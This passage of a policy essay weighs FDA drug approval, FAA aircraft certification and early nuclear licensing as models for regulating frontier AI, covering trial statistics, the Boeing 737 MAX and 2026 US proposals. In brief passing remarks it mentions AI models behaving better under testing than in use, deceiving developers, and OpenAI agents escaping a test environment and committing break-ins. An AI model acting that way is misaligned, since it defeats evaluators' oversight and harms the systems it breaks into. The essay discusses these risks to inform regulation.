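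The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required controlled studies showing that a drug worked, and it ended automatic approval for drugs the government hadn't objected to in time. Truth on the Market points out that proof of effectiveness would have made no difference to thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* calls Kefauver an opportunist for using the tragedy. Both are right about effectiveness, but the law also tightened control over experimental drugs and generally required researchers to get patients' consent. Those rules were relevant to thalidomide because the American victims had been exposed to it through such an experiment.

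### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States now goes through seven steps:

1. *Permission to test.* After laboratory and animal studies, the company tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people. It can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. *Phase I.* Researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose.
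3. *Phase II.* Up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works.
4. *Phase III.* Researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients.
5. *The dossier.* The company submits its results, manufacturing data and proposed label.
6. *The decision.* The FDA approves the drug or explains what is missing.
7. *Monitoring after sale.* The FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and can require more trials.

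The FDA's rough figures imply that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter clinical trials complete all three phases. About 70% get through phase I, a third of those get through phase II, and 25 to 30% of those get through phase III.

Monitoring is necessary because even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If it affects one in 10,000, the chance falls to 26%, and a single case might look like a coincidence. Yet at that rate, a drug that millions of people take could injure hundreds of them.

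Companies have much less reason to finish follow-up studies quickly once they can sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later the companies had completed 26 of them, or 31%, and had submitted another 8 for the FDA to review. The FDA can in principle withdraw a drug from sale, but it is reluctant to withdraw one that patients rely on just because a study is late. An AI regulator that let a developer release a model on the promise of later tests would face the same problem, because millions of users would already depend on the model.

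### Why a veto makes companies test more

Suppose a company thinks its new drug has a 50% chance of working. A trial gives a good result 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it does not. One good result raises the chance that the drug works to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A company that could profit from a useless drug might choose to run no trials. If the regulator requires 90% confidence that the drug works, the company has to run two trials, and both must succeed.

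If a useless drug has a 20% chance of passing each of two independent trials, it will pass both only 4% of the time. A drug that works and has an 80% chance of passing each trial will pass both 64% of the time, so 36% of such drugs fail through bad luck. Companies could get many of these approved by running more trials, but patients would have to wait. A stricter standard therefore keeps out more useless drugs but delays or loses more that work, and regulators can reduce both errors at once only with better or larger trials.

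Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the expense of approval regulation comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Speeding up that decision would therefore save less than one might expect.

A drug company also needs the regulator's goodwill for its later products, which matter most to it because patents make the newest drugs the most profitable. A trusted company is more likely to win approval and may get it sooner, while hiding a bad result might get one drug approved but endanger the approval of later ones. This incentive should suit AI well because frontier developers replace their models much more often than drug companies replace their products, so they would soon need the regulator's approval again.

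### What the 1962 law cost

Far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 and 17 a year in 1965–70. Development had taken a couple of years before the 1962 law, but by the mid-1970s it took most of a decade.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this the law had caused. He used the relationship between market size and new drugs in the years before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and he attributed the shortfall to it. To test whether the law had kept out ineffective drugs, he looked at expert ratings and at whether sales of new drugs held up once doctors had experience with them. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs each year, doubled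 the cost of developing one, and left the share of ineffective drugs unchanged. He put its net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), in the journal that had carried Peltzman's study, and economists have argued about his estimates ever since. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before the law passed, and drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Peltzman's method therefore probably counts some losses as effects of the law when they had other causes.

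His test of effectiveness is even weaker. Many patients recover on their own and credit whatever they were taking, so a useless drug can sell well for years. The 1962 law led to better evidence by requiring a review of drugs that had reached the market since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. Companies had been selling those products to doctors who had plenty of experience with them.

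According to a 1977 essay republished by the Cato Institute, the same drug manufacturers generally made bigger claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was lighter, than in the United States. Concern for their reputations was evidently not enough to keep them equally honest in both places.

The rise in the cost of developing drugs is harder to dispute, though its cause is less clear. According to Econlib, the average cost per approved drug, in 2013 dollars, rose 14-fold, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. These figures include spending on failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. Costs kept rising long after 1962, so that year's law cannot explain most of the increase. High costs favour big companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major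 reason for the higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. A similar shift in AI would matter less at the frontier, where only a few rich companies compete, than among the smaller firms just behind it.

### The people who die waiting

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell called the gap between American and foreign approvals the "drug lag". He compared the drugs that Britain and the United States had introduced between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States.

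Beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, became the standard example of the harm from slow drug approval. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* dates the first American approval of propranolol, a beta blocker, to 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. The FDA took years longer to approve it for angina and high blood pressure. Critics estimate that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

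That figure deserves some caution. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so many patients could have had propranolol for angina before the FDA approved that use. Americans were also waiting for practolol, a beta blocker that British patients got in 1970. Within a few years doctors found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. An estimate of the delay's effects should include both the protection from practolol and the loss of access to safer beta blockers.

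The FDA has a much stronger reason to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one. Patients injured by a new drug can be identified from their medical records, and they can sue. When a drug is late, the people who die as a result die of an illness they already had, so only statistics can reveal these deaths, and the families may never learn that a treatment existed abroad. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained in a passage quoted by Econlib that congressional hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count, while he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug.

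The imbalance can shift when patients organise, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s. A frontier AI regulator would face a similar imbalance. Vetoing a model that would have sped up medical research by six months would leave no identifiable victims, while approving one that helped somebody build a weapon would end regulators' careers. But a regulator that has never seen a very large disaster may come to think one unlikely, which could make it too lenient about that risk.

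### Does faster review make drugs less safe?

Congress tried to reduce the delay in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay the FDA to review their drugs, and in return the FDA aims to decide by a deadline. The original deadlines were 12 months for standard drugs and six for urgent ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) notes that Congress shortened the standard deadline in 1997. The FDA used the fees to increase its staff by 60%, according to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024), and reviews became much quicker.

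In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, reasoning that reviewers rushing to meet a deadline might make more mistakes. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

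Another group, led by the economist Tomas Philipson, weighed the benefits of the user fee laws against the harm. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000, even on very pessimistic assumptions. The comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the low estimate of years saved is about 2.5 times the upper estimate of years lost.

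The two findings are compatible. Extra reviewers can speed up decisions without making them careless, while a fixed deadline encourages haste in the hardest cases. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, writes that the quick approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. He also argues that people who cannot get an approved treatment often use an unapproved one, which may be unsafe or useless. Users who had to wait for an American AI model could likewise turn to a foreign one that nobody had checked.

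The Trump administration has pushed for faster drug reviews. In 2025 the FDA created a "national priority" voucher that promises a decision in one to two months, and it granted the first approval under the voucher on 9 December, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration Updates for the Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026). Companies can qualify by lowering their prices or moving production to the United States, neither of which bears on whether a drug is safe. Officials can therefore offer faster decisions in exchange for concessions, and an AI regulator with the same discretion could do the same.

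The FDA announced plans in April 2025 to phase out some animal testing, and the government cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency, though it said drug reviewers would not be affected. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart issued ten principles for using AI in drug development. The user fee law expires in September 2027, so Congress will have to decide again how much review capacity to fund and what deadlines to set.

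### "Just like an FDA drug"

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on 6 May 2026 that the government was studying an executive order on new AI models. Under the order, models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released to the public only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The immediate worry was the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that Hassett wanted every AI lab to go through the process and that CAISI might review the models.

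The idea did not last long. Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down the remark inside the administration. David Sacks said the real danger was that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking abilities, and that the answer was to strengthen American computer systems. A leaked draft of the order would have given the government access to some models for 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed. It also stated that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Even so, Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker". The version he signed in June expressly rules out a licensing requirement, which Sacks cited as proof that it was no "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

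Critics outside the government mostly argued from the FDA's record. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* said that waiting for officials had held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. *Out of Control* noted that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. It also argued that AI models produce speech, so requiring prior approval might violate the First Amendment.

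Comparing 15 years with 15 months is misleading because the longer period starts with the discovery of a drug, and the FDA's final review usually takes up less than one year of it. Drug trials are slow because researchers must recruit patients and wait for their bodies to respond, whereas testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But even a 90-day review would use up a quarter of a model's useful life if something better replaces it after a year.

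Görgen makes the opposite objection, that the plan never resembled the FDA closely enough. The FDA is a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules and publishes its reviews, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft order gave the most sensitive testing to the National Security Agency, whose findings would be secret. An intelligence agency may be well placed to judge whether a model can break into computers, but it has no duty to tell the public what it finds, and it might rather use a dangerous ability than have the developer remove it.

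### How well frontier AI meets the conditions

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell compared drugs with frontier AI and concluded that the conditions for approval regulation might not yet exist. They did not consider the obstacles permanent, and some have since shrunk.

An approval has to apply to an identifiable product. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. A customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either can change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. This has become harder since 2024, because newer models do better when they have more computing time to work on a problem. The same model might pass a safety test with a small computing budget and fail with a large one. An approval would need to cover a model together with its tools and the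 computing it may use, much as the FDA approves a drug at a particular dose.

The firms are easier to identify than the products. Drug regulators rely on companies' compliance departments to find out what the companies are doing. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell could name only two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with similar staff assigned to document how they assessed catastrophic risks. By early 2026 twelve companies had safety frameworks. But far more companies build products on top of frontier models, and they often lack the information needed to test the models properly.

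Testing remains the most serious weakness in applying drug-style approval to AI. Drug trials produce enough cases to estimate how often a known harm will occur, but frontier AI has had no catastrophes from which to make such an estimate. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a model with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because testers tend to examine dangers they have already imagined. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

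Many more tests exist now than in 2024, and CAISI has carried out 40 evaluations of models before release, according to Görgen. But testers have become better at measuring what a model can do than at estimating how likely it is to cause a disaster. After its biology tests, for example, Anthropic could no longer make a simple argument that its models were safe, but the tests did not establish how dangerous the models were. A regulator could refuse approval on that basis, but it would be acting on a lack of evidence that the model was safe, whereas the FDA can usually point to a measured harm or a failed trial.

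Regulators must also be able to see development and testing. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and an official registration, so a company can hardly run one in secret. Training a frontier model requires huge data centres, so Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators might be able to detect it through the firms that supply the computing. The US government has since rescinded the order that made developers report large training runs and share test results. Outsiders now see more of the companies' testing than they did in 2024, but largely on terms the companies accept.

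This is a bigger problem for AI because a model can do harm before its release. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody afterward, but thieves can steal an unreleased model, and OpenAI's escaped agents did their damage during a test. A veto over sales would have come too late to prevent that damage. The first step in drug law, permission to begin human trials, is a better precedent. An AI equivalent would require a developer to show that its test environment is secure before it tests a model with dangerous abilities, or even before it trains one.

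Enforcement depends on doctors, pharmacists and insurers, who help keep unapproved drugs off the market because they could otherwise lose their licences or money. Nobody does this for AI yet. In banking, where the government does more of the enforcement itself, American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Frontier AI would need far fewer because it has only a handful of developers, but the examiners would have to understand the technology about as well as the people they were checking.

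Foreign developers are the hardest case, because an unsafe drug approved abroad mostly harms patients abroad, while people anywhere can download a model whose developer publishes its weights. Carpenter and Ezell offer one encouraging precedent. European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American system, when many people would have expected American standards to fall to match theirs. Many observers now think Europe's rules are stricter. That change took decades, during which countries could learn from each other's mistakes, and an AI catastrophe that crossed borders might not leave them that opportunity.

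## Aviation: certification, delegated checks and accident investigation

American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal regulation before most Americans had flown. In the early 1920s almost anyone could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an airline business with a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and no proper airports or marked routes. In 1925 Congress let private companies carry airmail under contract, which attracted big investors who then had money to lose. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, exaggerated when he called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it, since the large meatpackers had wanted government inspectors too.

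Some members of Congress feared that a federal law would take power from the states or give Hoover too much power. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and recommended a federal regulator in little more than a month. Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, puts more weight on the constitutional division of power between the states and the federal government, a 1919 international convention on air navigation, and experience with flights across the Canadian border.

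President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The government agreed to light the air routes and run navigation aids as well as regulate the industry. The first regulations, issued that December, required licences for aircraft in interstate commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. MacCracken, the first regulator, had helped draft the Act and had been general counsel of an airmail carrier. In 1930, after leaving office, he helped run the meetings at which the government gave most airmail contracts to three large airlines, which fits the theory of regulatory capture.

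The Act made one department responsible for promoting aviation, running its navigation aids and investigating its accidents. This conflict of interest became obvious in 1935, when an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline and its crew, but a Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed the department's navigation aids. Congress set up a separate accident board in 1938, but it lasted only two years.

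### From the Grand Canyon to the FAA

On 30 June 1956 two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart and collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both had left the controlled airways for more direct routes, and their pilots may have been giving the passengers a better view. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* recounts that a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports from both aircraft about 18 minutes before the collision. Both were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. The controller had no duty to warn aircraft outside controlled airspace and did not warn these two.

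Experts had been warning of such a collision for years. The United States had 80 mid-air collisions from 1950 to 1955, though none between two large airliners. An official committee had proposed modern radar and radio beacons in 1948. *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983) describes how the Commerce Department then repeatedly cut the budget of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran air traffic control. By 1955 the agency had no more staff than in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949.

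Funding came quickly after the collision, but creating a new agency took more than two years. In May 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, proposed an independent body to control both civil and military use of airspace. Three further collisions killed 61 people. *Air Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, stresses two in 1958 between military and civilian aircraft. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the last of the three collisions, and President Eisenhower signed it 94 days later, on 23 August 1958. As with the 1852 steamboat law, someone had already worked out a solution by the time Congress acted.

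The new Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967, wrote the safety rules and controlled the airspace. Nobody else in the executive branch could overrule its head on safety. The agency still had a duty to promote aviation, which Congress removed only in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

### Certificates, orders and investigations

Official checks on an airliner begin years before the first passenger boards:

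1. *Type certificate.* The manufacturer shows by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets each published standard.
2. *Production certificate.* The FAA confirms that the factory can build copies that match the approved design.
3. *Airworthiness certificate.* Each individual aircraft needs one before it enters service.
4. *Licences for people and airlines.* Pilots and mechanics must qualify, and the airline needs its own permission to operate.
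5. *Airworthiness directives.* If a danger appears in service, the FAA can order owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. Relying on a single sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours exceeds that limit by a factor of 10,000. Two such sensors, if they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰), which is well within the limit. Two sensors that ice up in the same cloud do not fail independently, so they give much less protection.

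The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it fully from the Transportation Department in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines. It can't fine anyone or issue binding orders. Its power comes from access to the evidence and from publishing its findings and recommendations. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in damages suits, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

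Near misses have a separate reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports.

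### How much of the safety record is due to regulation?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight, as reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. The right-hand column converts their figures.

| Period | Risk per boarding | Deaths per 10 million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 29 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 13 |
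| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 7.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 3.7 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 1.3 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 0.7 |

Fatal accidents per flight had already fallen steeply before 1968. Boeing's records, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, show more than 35 fatal accidents per million jet departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, counts one per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million, though its figure also includes propeller aircraft.

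Recent totals vary by source. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. Airbus and Boeing both left it out of their 2025 statistics because investigators had not yet classified the cause.

The Boeing figures don't show that the FAA, which opened at the end of 1958, caused the improvement in the 1960s. The figures are worldwide, the 1959 rate rests on few flights, and crews were still learning to fly jets. Better equipment clearly mattered. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, has a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. The previous generation's rate is at least three times as high, although both fly under the same rules. However, Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it pioneered the newer design, and richer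 airlines tend to own newer aircraft.

However, equipment cannot be the whole explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the death risk was more than 30 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft models. Those countries also differ in training, airports, official oversight and wealth.

Regulation also helped spread safety equipment. The FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warnings after the 1974 Virginia crash, and Congress required collision-warning devices in 1987, a year after a mid-air collision over California killed 82 people. In the late 1990s American airlines, manufacturers and officials began a voluntary effort to cut the risk of death by 80% in ten years. They cut it by 83%, largely without new rules. No credible estimate separates the effects of these causes. Regulation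 probably contributed most by making every airline adopt what the best ones had learned, and less by inventing the improvements.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within about two years. Boeing had launched it in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Instead of designing a new aircraft, Boeing put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, so that the agency could amend the old certificate and look mainly at the changes. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required it.

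The new engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and react within about four seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic and the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply.

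Boeing's own employees did much of the official checking of the 737 MAX. Under delegation, the FAA authorises a manufacturer's staff, who are still paid by the company, to decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

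In September 2020 the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to describe MCAS to outsiders as a new function because doing so might lead to more scrutiny and training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

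In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as strong and let it operate at lower speeds. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. He was later tried for fraud and acquitted, but Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

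The FAA also made mistakes. It received separate documents about MCAS but never combined them into a full account of it. On other safety questions, FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the regulatory system was broken.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail, and the crew landed safely but did not fully report what had happened. The next day the same aircraft crashed into the sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.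 On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the FAA did so on 13 March.

The MAX returned to service in late 2020 with software that compares two sensors, and pilots now train for the failure in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work, and forbids managers from interfering with those employees. The act limits delegation on new features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

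Since then the FAA has taken powers from Boeing and given some of them back:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX |
| 2022 | It does the same for the Boeing 787 |
| January 2024 | After a panel blows out of a MAX in flight, it caps production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | It renews Boeing's delegated authority for three years |
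| September 2025 | It lets Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | It raises the production cap to 42 a month |

The renewal keeps Boeing's delegated authority in force into 2028. In the same month that Boeing regained some of its certificates, the FAA proposed fining it $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a colleague, who held delegated authority, to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards. The proposed fine equals about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The production cap was a far more serious penalty. The MAX had no further fatal crashes through the end of 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

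### Can a regulator do without delegation?

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, told the Senate that bringing all the delegated work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Boeing alone had about 1,500 people with delegated authority, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen employees. Even with the money, the agency would have had trouble hiring engineers who knew the 737 as well as those who had built it.

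Every safety regulator relies on companies to some extent. The FDA, for instance, lets drug makers run their own trials, but its staff judge the results. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on which decisions the regulator keeps. Boeing's engineers had the knowledge the FAA needed, but they worked for managers with a delivery schedule, and Boeing largely decided which changes to present as important. A regulator can delegate thousands of routine findings and still decide for itself which features are new and which failures would be catastrophic.

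The numbers are more favourable for AI, because the government testing body that Khan suggests would examine only about five developers. It would still need the companies to say how they trained a model and what their own tests found, so a duty to disclose this, backed by penalties for concealment, matters as much as who runs the tests.

### Anthropic's proposal

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and named the FAA as the kind of agency to copy. Axios noted that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day as the essay in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which does not mention aviation.

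The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and confirm each year that they had followed their own safety framework.

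Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish its disagreements. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop for lenient evaluators, as steamboat owners once did with inspectors. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. This plan also delegates checks, but to people outside the company, which avoids the worst feature of Boeing's arrangement.

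Anthropic's main option would give the agency less power to block a release than the comparison with the FAA implies. A manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's option, a developer could release a model unless the agency established one of four violations: missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

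One suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But if the evaluator missed a danger and the reports were in order, the agency could not act even if it had noticed the danger itself.

### How far the comparison holds

A design flaw shared by a whole fleet usually destroys aircraft one at a time. Regulators grounded the MAX after two crashes, when nearly 400 were in service. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, but millions of them can run at once, and a person who finds a way around one copy's safeguards can use it on all the others. Using a second copy to check the first gives much less protection than adding a second sensor to an aircraft, because the two copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

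Engineers can also measure how quickly an aircraft's metal fatigues and how often a pump breaks, so they can estimate whether a design meets the one-in-a-billion standard. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI model will deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. Unlike the weather that aircraft must withstand, attackers look for weaknesses in AI models.

An approved aircraft design stays the same until the FAA accepts a change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

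An experimental aircraft, whose design is not yet approved, also needs a special certificate, which normally confines early test flights to approved areas and essential crew. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) considered this rule as a precedent for AI systems that companies use internally, but focused more on dangerous microbes, chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closer to AI in how quickly and irreversibly harm can spread. Amodei himself expects that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

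Withdrawing a model can be easier than grounding an aircraft if the developer runs the model on its own computers. The day after the Commerce Department's June order on foreign users, Anthropic disabled the two models concerned for all customers (Miami Herald, 2026). A regulator cannot have copies disabled in this way once people have downloaded them.

Accident investigation carries over to AI better than certification does. An AI system can leave a fuller record than the wreckage and flight recorders of a crashed airliner, because a developer can log everything a model reads and writes and then run the same model again. But the company holds the logs and can delete them, and a downloaded model may leave none. An AI accident board would therefore need a law requiring developers to keep logs, and the power to seize them. It would also have to work quickly, because a frontier model may be obsolete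 before a year-long inquiry ends. Airlines complain that late investigations hold back safety, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the government. Its definition covers stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under this definition, OpenAI might have had no duty to report its agents' July break-ins, which hurt nobody, unless the agents' escape counted as deception. A similar aviation rule would require reports of crashes but not near misses.

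A better rule would cover any escape from a test environment, whatever the damage, and pass the lesson on to every other developer. Employees could also report confidentially to a body that cannot punish them. But their anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, while a report about an unreleased model could immediately identify the company and perhaps the small team that worked on it.

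## Nuclear power: a licence and inspectors on site

American companies were already selling drugs and flying passengers when the federal government began to regulate them, but in nuclear power the government came before private companies. It built the earliest reactors for its weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a near monopoly of the technology under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and private companies could not use atomic energy commercially.

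The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors under licence for the first time. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The Act also required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it, while the commission continued to make nuclear weapons.

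### One agency to promote and to police

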